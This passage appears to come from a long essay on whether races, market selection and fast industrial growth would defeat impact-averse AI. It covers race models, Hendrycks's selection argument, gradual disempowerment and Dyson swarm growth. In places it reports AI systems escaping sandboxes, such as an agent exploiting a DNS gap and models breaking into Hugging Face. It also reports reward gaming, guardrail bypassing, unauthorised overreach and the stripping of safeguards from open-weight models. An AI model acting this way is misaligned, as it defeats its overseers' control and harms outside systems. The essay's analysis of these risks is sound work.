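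The calculation changes if teams know less. Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/M. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/M. But with n teams, it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss balance when s = M ÷ (en). If each team knows only its own capability, s = c ÷ (en − e + 1). In both cases, s is also capped at 1.

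Averaging over all the capabilities that the teams might have gives these chances of a disaster:

| Teams | Enmity e | Maximum capability M | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

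More teams and more enmity usually make a disaster more likely, but adding teams can lower the risk slightly when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. With enmity (e) at 0.5 and the importance of skill (M) at 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

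Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that information increases the danger. A team has more reason to cut corners if it knows that it is weak or that a rival is close behind.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model with a formula for each team's expected gain, and racing leaves both teams worse off. In the table's first row, where all capabilities are known, each team can expect 1/6, compared with 1/2 if both were completely safe. The paper proposes a windfall clause, a promise by developers to share any extraordinary profits, which would make losing the race less painful.

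Teams in the model take precautions only because a disaster would hurt them too, so the model needs some care when applied to impact-averse AI. A backer who would be happy to see probes launched has no such reason to pay for an AI that refuses to launch them. If teams valued an outcome at 1 whether or not it included a launch, none of them would give up any speed to prevent one.

### Later models of the race

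*To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which developers must complete a certain number of steps to win. Taking precautions adds a cost at each step, and teams that skip them advance faster. But a careless team may suffer a setback, which becomes more likely the more often it has skipped precautions. The setback affects only that team and can take it out of the race, so cautious developers have a better chance than they do in the 2013 model.

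*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players in a real experiment turned to unsafe development when they were losing. A developer slowed down by an impact penalty could therefore have a reason to drop it.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms share the risk of a disaster. They can race forever if the risk is low, but a high risk rules out racing. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace, which seems to contradict the earlier finding that ignorance is safest. The findings probably differ because teams in the 2013 model choose only once. Firms that choose repeatedly can check whether a rival is still holding back, but not if the rival's capabilities are hidden.

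Fear of a disaster would then keep people backing restrained systems only while they considered the danger high. By the time anyone can build an interstellar probe, unrestrained AIs may have served their backers for decades without harming them.

Some critics doubt that racing benefits the racer. Supporters of a race often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that speed increases several risks to the racer, that the prize may be smaller than it looks, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that developers who abandon safety may still reach superintelligence first. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 artificial general intelligence projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns.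 The model should count fewer projects, since most of the 72 may never have had a realistic chance of winning.

A reader in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the 2013 model, pointed out that an AI may need some safety to be effective in the real world. If so, the score c − s is wrong for small amounts of caution, because the first precautions would raise a team's capability. An impact-averse AI would benefit from this only if its caution also made it better at its job.

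### Natural selection among AIs

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, makes a broader argument that does not need a finishing line. Companies and armies will adopt whichever AIs serve them best, competitors will copy those AIs, and the ones that spread most will tend to be selfish. "Selfish" here means that an AI behaves in ways that spread its own kind at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. Evolution by natural selection requires three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin set out:

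1. Variation: individuals differ in their traits.
2. Retention, or inheritance: later versions resemble earlier ones.
3. Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others.

Hendrycks's argument about side-constraints, which are rules that limit how an AI may pursue its goal, applies most directly to an impact penalty. In his example, one company tells its AI never to break the law, and a less responsible company tells its AI not to get caught. The AI with the stricter rule has fewer options, as in Carlsmith's example, so Hendrycks expects it to do worse in general, even if the other AI rarely breaks the law.

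Even a small advantage adds up if it persists. Suppose 90% of AIs are restrained at first, and each unrestrained AI has ten successors for every nine that a restrained one has. Restrained AIs would make up 52% of all AIs after 20 generations and about 4% after 50. Hendrycks notes that generations of AI could be very short, possibly only minutes.

AI products vary in restraint. In the office tests described earlier, DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised changes about three times as often as GPT-5.4. Products also commonly inherit traits from earlier models, especially open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A report by two US congressional committees (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) describes how companies can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products, which keep the original's training and behaviour. But according to the same report, users can strip the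 safeguards from one powerful open-weight model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Capability may therefore pass from one version to the next more reliably than restraint.

The third condition is less certain. Some models spread faster than others, but Hendrycks's conclusion holds only if restraint is one of the things that slow a model's spread. In the office tests, the more careful models finished as many tasks as the careless ones. If buyers see no difference in performance, or prefer careful models, selection will not remove restraint.

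Hendrycks also points to the history of AI, in which developers repeatedly gave up some understanding and control to get better performance. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Later systems taught themselves, and language models picked up abilities that their makers had not expected. This is good evidence that developers will sacrifice a safety property for a large gain, but not necessarily for a small one. How far it applies to impact penalties therefore depends on how much they slow an AI down.

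### Breeding and wild evolution

In *The Selfish Machine*, the main published reply, Boudry and Friederich argue that a process can be more or less Darwinian, and that it becomes less so when someone directs it from above. They don't share a general optimism about AI. In a forum post with the same title, Boudry writes that Friederich is much more worried about AI risk than he is.

In *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs*, Boudry compares AI development to the domestication of animals. People bred dogs to be friendly and obedient, and they could select AIs for similar traits. Boudry expects this to work even in a highly competitive race, because companies would still choose AIs that do what customers want.

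The comparison does weaken the argument that competition must produce selfish AIs. A developer can retrain each new model to be careful, however careless the earlier models were, so a disadvantage doesn't have to build up over 50 generations as it does in the example above.

The analogy with animal breeding gives less support to impact-averse AI, because breeders select for what they want. A guard dog can be gentle with its owner and dangerous to everyone else. An AI that is helpful, honest and obedient to its company would launch probes if the company told it to. To get an AI that refused, the people selecting AI systems would have to value restraint that protects distant places and future people.

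Domestication can also produce traits that nobody wanted. Reinforcement learning trains an AI by rewarding it for passing tests, and more capable models get better at gaming the rewards. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that this includes bypassing safety guardrails when cheating brings a higher score.

Selection by people also lasts only while people control which systems get made. Hendrycks expects people to lose influence over new AIs once older AIs design them. People would likewise lose influence over factories that copied themselves on asteroids, far from any human inspector. Selection by people may therefore be reasonably favorable to restraint on Earth today, yet end before the launch decision.

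### Losing influence without a villain

Hendrycks's story includes companies that weaken their AIs' rules. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could lose control even if nobody behaves badly and no AI tries to seize power.

Companies have served people partly because they need workers and customers, and states partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, a company that keeps people in charge of its decisions may be slower and more expensive than one that doesn't. Each decision to replace a person can be sensible by itself. The effects also spread between institutions. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters, who then find it harder to get those companies regulated.

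People who wanted AI to leave the galaxy alone would lose influence in the same way. At present they can refuse to buy a product, resign from a laboratory or vote for a regulator. If AIs did most of the buying and most of the work, refusing to buy or resigning would have little effect, and voting might not have much either.

Impact-averse AIs could even contribute to this process. An AI that replaces one clerk has little effect on the world, so it may incur almost no penalty. But if 100 million such AIs each replaced one clerk, their combined effect would be enormous. Armstrong and Levinstein noticed this problem with large numbers of low-impact AIs.

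The account depends on AI replacing people in nearly every role and on institutions failing to respond while it happens. A partial loss of human influence is at least as plausible. The owners of AI companies might keep their influence long after other people had lost theirs, and the launch decision would then depend on what that small group wanted.

### Reasons to back a restrained system

Backers may have good reasons to prefer restrained systems. A company that gives an AI access to its bank account and customer records has to deal with the consequences of the AI's mistakes, so it might well pay more for a slower system that never exceeds its instructions.

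*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a market that developers share in proportion to their speed, but nobody adopts a careless developer's product if the carelessness is discovered. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two developers share a market worth 10, precautions cost 1, and a careless developer is twice as fast as a careful one. If both are careful, each earns 5 − 1 = 4. If one becomes careless, it takes two thirds of the market and earns 6.67, unless buyers find out. If the chance of discovery is above 40%, the careless developer's expected earnings are below 4, so it would do better to stay careful.

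Pressure from buyers works best for faults they can detect. They would notice if an AI deleted a database, but they could not easily tell whether it would agree to send out space probes in 50 years, because it has never been in a position to do so. A developer could therefore quietly drop this part of an AI's restraint with little risk to sales.

Insurance could have a similar effect. Suppose that an unrestrained AI does $1 million of damage in one job out of every 1,000. Insuring it would cost at least $1,000 per job, so a harmless AI could charge up to $1,000 more and still be the cheaper choice. But insurers only price losses that someone can claim for, and nobody could file a claim if probes took apart a lifeless planet around another star.

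Backers also have a strong reason to avoid AI systems reckless enough to cause a global catastrophe, which would kill investors and customers along with everyone else. Even the teams in the 2013 model take some precautions for this reason. But the wish to survive gives backers only a weak reason to avoid systems that would expand into space. An investor could reject any system with a 1% chance of destroying the Earth and still welcome one that would industrialise the Solar System.

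Backers also have an obvious reason to fear an AI that gathers resources for itself, since they would not control those resources. Attainable utility preservation would reassure them, because it penalises the AI for gaining power. But they would probably want an exception for power that the AI gained on their behalf. With that exception, the AI could take over an industry or build a Dyson swarm without disobeying anyone.

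All of these incentives favour reliable and obedient systems. These overlap with impact-averse systems for small jobs inside a company, but the two differ when an owner wants something very large. Regulators are then the most promising backers of restraint, because they can act for people who are neither owners nor customers. They would have to want limits on expansion and have authority over everyone capable of launching into space.

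### OpenAI's pause

In September 2026, OpenAI interrupted some of its most valuable work for safety reasons. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a document from that November, explains the safeguards it now uses. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, an agent training on a search task on September 20 found a gap in the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and the company stopped the job about two and a half hours later.

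OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1, while it investigated and added two independent layers of protection. It had already paused some training in August after a more serious incident in July, when its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run could continue.

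A leading developer was therefore willing to accept delay in the middle of a race, which a simple version of the displacement argument would not predict. But the sacrifice was limited. The pause lasted 11 days, and 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, says that ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for software developers kept running throughout, so customers had no reason to leave.

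The pause was also about control. OpenAI objected to an agent going where it wasn't allowed, and would presumably have objected just as much if the agent's effect had been tiny. The company remained willing to use AI on a very large scale. According to the Japanese report, it had combined 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An impact penalty would restrict even actions that an AI's owner had permitted, and the pause provides no evidence that OpenAI wants that.

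According to the Chinese report, the agent escaped even though OpenAI's training already penalised this kind of escape, which is discouraging for impact penalties. OpenAI decided to abandon that training run and start a new one with additional measures.

OpenAI's decision to delay a model called GPT-6.1 Astra is closer to a choice about impact. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company postponed the model's release at the end of September. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Customers pay for persistence, so OpenAI gave up a commercial advantage, at least for a time, because the model overreached. Impact aversion is meant to prevent much of the same overreach. But the delay was over unauthorised actions, and that concern would not have applied to a large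 project that a customer had ordered.

### The debate over keeping models internal

Employees can also back restrained systems, because a laboratory depends on their work. Mills spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Many employees no longer believed that their companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use.

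This shows real support for caution among the people who build the most capable systems, but that support may not decide what the companies do. Researchers told Mills they feared executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even when doing so was costly.

Buyers cannot reward or punish the behaviour of a model that a company keeps internal, but the company can still compete by using it for research, including research on the next model. Anthropic told Mills that a model does not become safe by staying internal. If the strongest AIs never leave their developers, a few executives, and perhaps the governments that supervise them, will choose between restrained and unrestrained systems.

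According to Mills, the employees fear models that deceive people or escape control. An obedient model that could safely transform the Solar System would ease most of those fears.

### The appeal of cheap models

Buyers' behaviour is less reassuring. The House Homeland Security Committee spent seven months investigating why American companies use Chinese open-weight models. It looked closely at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and concluded that companies like the models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the leading American ones. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity expert Mark Montgomery, who expects companies and utilities to ignore security and safety, "as always", if doing so lowers their upfront costs.

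The companies used the models for work such as customer assistance, programming and taking inventory. Nobody offered them a choice between an impact-averse model and an unrestrained one, so their decisions are weak evidence of how they would value an impact penalty. They may have chosen the models for their low price and accepted whatever safeguards came with them. An equally cheap restrained model might have sold just as well. The report also comes from politicians who want to reduce American dependence on China and have an interest in making the problem look serious.

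Still, the evidence fits the premise that buyers rarely pay extra to avoid risks that fall mainly on others. These companies would be unlikely to buy a restrained model if restraint made it noticeably more expensive.

A state that wants influence can also keep an AI system going when customers would not pay its full cost. The committee found that leading Chinese developers were making heavy losses while receiving money from state investment funds and subsidised computing power. It describes this as part of a strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. A state could in principle do the same for an impact-averse system, but it would need a reason to want one.

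One developer's restraint may also have only a short-lived effect. In April 2026, Anthropic judged its Mythos Preview model too dangerous for general release because of its hacking abilities. Five months later, according to the committee, an American AI developer reported that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, which anyone could download, could build complete cyberattacks at a comparable level. Withholding Mythos Preview may have given defenders time to prepare, but it did not stop similar abilities from becoming widely available.

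States could make safety and origin matter to companies that have mostly compared prices. The committee's recommendations, for example, include barring Chinese models from federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure. Its earlier examples suggest that governments tend to take such action late. A congressional committee warned about equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace it. A government that reacted as slowly to unrestrained AI could still change its suppliers afterwards, provided no probes had left for space in the meantime.

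## Can faster growth settle the contest before any interstellar launch?

Customers and regulators can favour restrained AI, but a rival could build so much industry that their preferences stopped mattering. On this view, whoever first industrialises the Earth or the Solar System will also decide whether probes go to other stars. This holds only if a small difference in speed or starting date grows into a very large difference in size, and if the largest party can decide for everyone else whether to launch.

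### Industry that copies itself

An ordinary factory depends on workers and parts from elsewhere, so it can't grow much faster than the economy around it. But if robots could mine and refine ore and build more robots and power plants, this self-replicating industry could keep doubling for as long as it had material and energy.

In 1980, NASA had a design for a self-replicating lunar factory, and Robert Freitas designed a self-replicating space probe. The replicating part of Freitas's probe weighed 500 tons and needed 500 years to copy itself, mostly because it gathered fuel slowly. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, treat 500 tons as an upper limit because Freitas made very conservative assumptions. Their own estimate is 30 grams, which they support with examples from nature. An acorn, for instance, weighs about a gram and grows into a structure that makes more acorns.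 They assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything found in nature and automate any task they can perform. On these assumptions, a project's size is not a fundamental obstacle, and even taking apart a planet requires only time, energy and equipment that builds more equipment.

Estimates of when factories will be able to copy themselves differ widely. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) proposes a factory that makes its own steel, aluminium, plastic and propellant while astronauts closely monitor it. The paper estimates that colonising the Solar System would cost $500 billion or more in total, and places a fully robotic factory in the very distant future. *The industrial explosion*, an essay from the research group Forethought, forecasts much faster progress because it assumes that AI has taken over all mental work. AIs would first direct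 human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers, and with current physical technology their factories could copy themselves about once a year. Nanotechnology might eventually allow faster copying.

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* argues that people have thought hard about how good AI might become but have rarely worked out how difficult a Dyson swarm would be to build. The construction times below are therefore rough guesses.

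### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for a Dyson swarm starts on Mercury, which is close to the Sun and has plenty of metal. Machines launch material from the surface and turn it into solar collectors. The collectors send energy back to Mercury to launch more material, and the cycle repeats until the planet is gone. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a critical essay, gives the plan's timescale as about 31 years, with collectors about as heavy as a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick.

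The last four years account for 99% of the material mined, so the total grows a hundredfold in that time, doubling about every seven months. At that rate, a swarm that was a thousandth complete would be finished in about six years.

The plan also assumes that a collector takes five years to build, but the number of collectors grows much faster than doubling every five years, because each finished collector supplies enough energy to make many more. Jordan Stone, whose model of competition in space draws on the plan, has called the five years "essentially the doubling time". That can't be right, because 31 years would then allow only about six doublings, multiplying the starting equipment by about 74.

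Heat may prevent the final surge. If all the Sun's power reached Mercury and turned into heat, the surface would have to reach about 97,000 kelvins to radiate it away, but the best heat-resistant material melts at about 4,000. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* estimates that taking the planet apart would reach its maximum heat after about two decades and then take decades to millennia longer than planned. If half the power lifted material and half became waste heat, disassembly would take at least 53 years at 4,000 kelvins and 850 years at 2,000, roughly where Mercury's rocks melt.

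Such a limit would make an early start less valuable. Output would grow exponentially for about twenty years and then level off, so a party that started a year or two later could reach the same level soon afterwards, provided it had its own planet to work on.

Asteroids are an alternative to Mercury. They are spread out, so they lose heat more easily, but the whole asteroid belt has only about 1/140 of Mercury's mass. To cover the same area with asteroid material, collectors would have to be about 0.004 mm thick, and it is unclear whether such thin sheets could stay rigid. Sandberg now prefers lightweight foil to the heavier collectors in the original plan.

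A swarm would also run out of room. Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025) points out that only a limited number of collector belts can orbit a star without crossing. Growth would therefore eventually stop even if material and heat were no problem.

### Stone's three stages

Stone published the three-stage model on the EA Forum on 30 November 2025. An actor could win the first stage, control of the Earth, through advanced AI or self-replicating machines. Stone guesses that this stage determines about 70% of the long-term future, the contest for the Solar System about 30%, and the contest for the galaxy almost nothing.

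Stone expects construction of a swarm to start between 2035 and 2060 and to take 20 to 60 years. When a commenter asked where that range came from, Stone said it rested mostly on an unpublished reworking of Armstrong and Sandberg's model, and that readers should treat it as a subjective opinion.

Stone's essay puts the output of 0.1% of a swarm at 700 million times the Earth's, which is too low. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) gives the Sun's output as 3.85 × 10²⁶ watts and humanity's power use in 2019 as 18.35 trillion watts. A thousandth of the Sun's output is therefore about 21 billion times what people use. Stone's figure would be right if the collectors turned about 3% of the sunlight into usable power. The error doesn't weaken the argument, because both figures are far beyond anything on Earth.

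Because the growth comes so late, a small head start can produce a large lead near the end. In Stone's example, after 36 years the actor who starts first has about five times as much energy as the second. That lead corresponds to a head start of about 17 months, with a doubling time of seven months.

Catching up is also expensive. Stone calculates that an actor's collector area would be about 80 times larger four years after the feedback began, and 150 times larger after five. If a company spent $500 million to start the process and a rival noticed four years later, the rival would need to invest $40 billion to match it. The rival might not be able to manufacture and launch that much equipment in time. But this assumes that both use the same technology. If the rival's machines doubled twice as fast, it could start with the same $500 million and catch up after another four years.

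The first mover might also be able to hide its work. It could pass for an asteroid-mining company for years, since thin collectors are hard to see from Earth and the Sun would block the view of any work on its far side. Stone is only about 20% confident that anyone could manage this, and thinks that even then it wouldn't stay hidden for long.

Even rivals that built swarms at the same speed might not be able to share the Sun peacefully. One rival could put its collectors closer to the Sun and shade everyone else's. The others could then move theirs closer still, until the heat became too hard to get rid of or the collectors melted. Stone thinks the rival with the best design might win this contest, which would make a lasting division of the Sun's energy less likely.

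Stone also considers whether an ambitious actor could send a ship straight to Alpha Centauri without developing the Solar System first. A rival that built a swarm first could probably do better, because it would have far more energy for launching probes and could interfere with the lasers that pushed or slowed the other actor's ship. On this argument, whoever controls the Sun's energy makes the launch decision.

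### Would rivals let anyone get ahead?

The commenter who doubted that any capable rival would allow a year's lead expected a swarm to be part of a much wider boom. Technology that could build a swarm from asteroids could presumably also build self-replicating industry on Earth. Everyone who had that technology would race to grow, and the commenter compared waiting a year to the United States deciding not to grow its economy for a century.

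Stone answered that a weaker country could still get ahead by changing its strategy. It might already have mines and factories in space, or make an investment that others thought too expensive. Its rivals might be too busy competing for survival on Earth, or it might build slowly and secretly until they could no longer stop it. Stone doubted that any economic power on Earth could compete with a swarm, but conceded that a superintelligent AI there might defeat a swarm run by a less intelligent one.

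Another commenter doubted that anyone could do this in secret. Most of the technology doesn't exist, and the commenter compared the people now working on its parts to a medieval blacksmith trying to build a modern battery factory. Closing the gap quickly would take a research programme larger than Apollo, which would be hard to hide. The owner of a swarm would also have to cope with radiation and send power and data between planets, so its dominance might not be permanent.

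These replies make it less likely that one unrestrained actor would surprise all the others. They do little to help an impact-averse AI, which could fall behind even if everyone started on the same day, because its penalty on impact might slow its growth.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

The contest might be over before anyone builds a swarm. Davidson (2025), in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, considers whether the country leading in AI could come to produce more than 99% of the world's output without attacking anyone. In the comments on Stone's essay, Davidson guessed that the Earth still has enough room for growth for one country to win this way without going to space.

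Under ordinary exponential growth, two economies that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. Davidson expects growth to speed up once AI can do both mental and physical work, because an economy could then use its output to make more workers. A simple version of this gives

Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is an economy's output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is kY, so a larger economy grows faster.

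Suppose one economy starts with 60 units of output and another with 40, and they don't trade or share technology. By the time the larger has grown tenfold, to 600, the smaller has reached only 100. When the larger reaches 6,000, the smaller is at about 118, and the larger economy's share of their combined output has risen from 60% to 98%. This kind of growth would worsen any handicap from an impact penalty, because falling behind would itself slow the restrained party's growth further.

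One objection Davidson considers is that countries trade, so the relevant economy may be a whole group of countries. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, and the rest of the world could outgrow it if those countries traded freely. A country or trading bloc would therefore need more than half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar change could give the United States about 70%.

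No country makes everything it needs, either. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level. The leader would still have more than half of the world's remaining output, and it might accept the loss if it expected its economy to recover within weeks or months. It might even threaten to end trade to get terms that preserved its lead.

Davidson is most persuaded by the objection that technology spreads. Others can copy, steal or buy what the leader has to discover. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, copied and improved on American training methods. American AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad. They might, for example, instruct workers in German factories to build robots, which would then be in Germany. To prevent this, a government would have to block sales that enriched its own economy. Davidson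 thinks a country could probably outgrow the world only if it made a large, coordinated effort.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the essay expected technology to spread much less once AIs did the secret research, because there would be no human employees to leak it and human spies could not join the research teams. Even a small nation could then outgrow the rest of the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo.

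Davidson's last objection is that people might refuse to join a bloc that could later turn on them. If 51 of 100 equally rich people could outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the winners could later do the same to the remaining 25. But a shared ideology or a binding promise could hold a bloc together, and a national government could stop its own citizens from splitting off.

A single company might outgrow the rest of the world, though Davidson considers this unlikely. It would need a monopoly on the best AI and a great deal of machinery. If it acquired $1 trillion of physical capital that doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, compared with about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. Davidson first estimated that doubling would take about a year just after human-level AI, which would be far too slow for the company to succeed. In a later note in the essay, Davidson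 considers success more plausible, because an explosion in software research might come first and speed up the machinery's growth.

Space could make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest would dominate even if others quickly matched its technology. Still, a country with 60% of the world's output might be able to claim only 60% of the Solar System. Stone's argument depends on the first claimant being able to take nearly everything, and Davidson leaves open whether it could.

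### How a small handicap compounds

To see how slower growth would affect an impact-averse AI, suppose that it and an unrestrained rival each start with 10⁹ kilograms (a million tonnes) of self-replicating machinery. The rival grows until it has 10²³ kilograms, about a third of the mass of Mercury. That 10¹⁴-fold increase takes about 46.5 doublings, or just under four years if each doubling takes a month.

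If the restrained party grows 10% more slowly, it completes about 41.9 doublings in that time. It is 4.65 doublings behind, which makes it about 25 times smaller. In general, if the unrestrained party grows by a factor G and the restrained party's growth rate is lower by a fraction δ, the gap between them is

G^δ

Here that is (10¹⁴)^0.1, or about 25. The formula doesn't include the doubling time, so slower growth for everyone would delay the result but not change it.

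The 10% is an invented figure, since nobody has measured how an impact penalty affects growth. The result depends heavily on it, and on how the penalty works:

| Situation of the restrained party | How many times larger the unrestrained party becomes |
|---|---|
| Grows 1% more slowly | 1.4 |
| Grows 10% more slowly | 25 |
| Grows 20% more slowly | 630 |
| Grows 10% more slowly but starts nine times larger | 2.8 |
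| Grows 10% more slowly, and all growth stops after 20 doublings | 4 |
| Grows 10% more slowly in only one doubling out of ten | 1.4 |
| Pauses once for six months, with a doubling time of one month | 64 |
| Pauses once for six months, with a doubling time of one year | 1.4 |
| Stops after two doublings | 25 trillion |

The last row is the earlier example of an AI under attainable utility preservation, whose penalty for a third doubling exceeded the value of its task. Such an AI would lose an industrial race.

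If growth reaches a limit, the outcome depends on whether the parties share their resources. If each had its own 10²³ kilograms of material, and the unrestrained party doubled every month until it reached its limit and then left its rival alone, the restrained party would catch up about five months later. If both drew on the same 10²³ kilograms, the unrestrained party would have about 96% of the material when the supply ran out, and the restrained party could never catch up by growing. The Sun's energy is also shared, so a limit on growth would help the restrained party less in space than it would if the two were countries with their own land.

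Starting with more machinery helps the restrained party, but perhaps not for long enough. If it began with nine tenths of all machinery and its growth rate was 10% lower, its rival would overtake it after the rival had doubled about 32 times. If the two started with a million tonnes of machinery between them and grew until they had used up 10²³ kilograms of material, the rival would end up with about 77% of the total. The restrained party would have to start 25 times larger than its rival to still be equal when the rival had grown 10¹⁴-fold.

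A penalty that applies only to irreversible steps might hardly slow an AI's growth. Building reusable factories and solar panels might incur no penalty, so the AI might slow down only when it was about to destroy something it could not replace. But if it stopped to look for a reversible method, even a short pause could be disastrous when industry doubled every month. If it refused to take planets apart, it would have to rely on asteroids, which might be irreplaceable too.

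### The energy needed for a launch

An unrestrained party could launch without winning the industrial contest. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that about six hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to start colonising every reachable galaxy. A party with 4% of the Sun's output could collect that much energy in just over six days, and one with 0.1% could do so in about eight months.

Even a restrained party 25 times larger than its rival would therefore have to stop that rival from launching. Industrial dominance settles the question in favour of restraint only if the dominant party is able and willing to control everyone else's access to space.

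Stone believes that the owner of even a primitive swarm could do this. The swarm could power lasers and other weapons and disrupt a rival's propulsion. Stone also cites a post by Fin Moorhouse, a researcher at Forethought, on how one actor might shut others out of space. Such an actor could win by keeping its rivals on Earth, so it would not need to grow faster than they do.

Control could begin much earlier than the swarm. Stone lists several advantages that might last through the arrival of advanced AI, including physical access to asteroids, fuel depots and the Moon's poles, as well as early military systems such as autonomous interceptors. Stone thinks even a very capable AI could not undo these advantages quickly, because it could not instantly coordinate the people and organisations involved.

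In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, and they list races to grab resources beyond Earth among the dangers. Governments would have to make decisions about space much faster than usual, with institutions that still worked at human speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want people to start designing a legal framework for property claims in space now rather than leave everything to future AI. International treaties might limit such claims before anyone could enforce them with weapons. Stone thinks the report takes the race to other stars too seriously, since the Sun's energy would probably determine the winner beforehand.

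### Industry in space in 2026

Nobody is close to building a Dyson swarm. Four astronauts flew around the Moon and back on the ten-day Artemis II mission in 2026 (Steer 2026, *Today's space race could turn fatal*). Japan's Hayabusa2 and NASA's OSIRIS-REx brought back small asteroid samples a few years earlier, and the start-ups Karman+ and AstroForge have each raised tens of millions of dollars to mine asteroids. None of these projects involves building machines from material found in space.

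Plans for AI computing in orbit are more advanced, because solar panels above the atmosphere can supply a data centre with nearly constant power. Stone reported in late 2025 that Google was working on Project Suncatcher to run machine learning in space, and that Elon Musk had discussed using solar-powered satellites for the same purpose. Musk's company SpaceX had already launched 9,000 Starlink communications satellites. Hardware sent into deeper space still has little capacity. *The First Dyson Swarm Node*, an enthusiastic newsletter article, describes a payload with eight terabytes of storage, about as much as a few laptops hold, that the company Lonestar sent around the Moon in 2025.

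The launch business already shows some of the self-reinforcing growth that Stone worries about. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026) attributes this to reusable rockets, companies that make most of their own parts, and experience gained with each flight. All three help the leader extend its lead, so the market is likely to become highly concentrated.

Early arrivals may also get more say over who comes next. The Belfer Center's *New space race* makes this point about the Moon's south pole, where the United States and China are competing for access to water ice. The magazine Phenomenal World (2026) reports that companies seeking monopoly power in low Earth orbit have weakened the licensing process. American licences now last longer and are easier to get and transfer.

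Governments could intervene, but competition between states discourages them. According to the Bennett School of Public Policy, no American administration has a strong incentive to curb SpaceX, because that would slow the country in its race with China. The British government had a similar reason to tolerate the East India Company. If an asteroid-mining company began to build a swarm, its government might tolerate that too, for fear that another country would do it first.

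## How much is gained by launching first?

If people put off the decision to launch, they could lose stars in two ways. The expansion of the universe slowly carries distant galaxies out of reach, and a rival may settle the others first. People would lose very little to expansion over any period they plan for. The risk from rivals is harder to judge, because it depends on how quickly anyone responds to a rival's launch and on whether a latecomer can take a star from whoever got there first.

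### Reaching every galaxy from one star

Armstrong and Sandberg's plan is to send probes directly from the Solar System to other galaxies, rather than advance slowly from star to star as earlier writers imagined. A fixed launcher, such as a long magnetic gun, fires each probe at its own galaxy. The probe coasts for millions or billions of years, brakes with a rocket and lands on a planet or asteroid. It then builds a Dyson swarm to power a second wave of launches to that galaxy's stars. Two or three generations of probes could claim nearly every star within reach.

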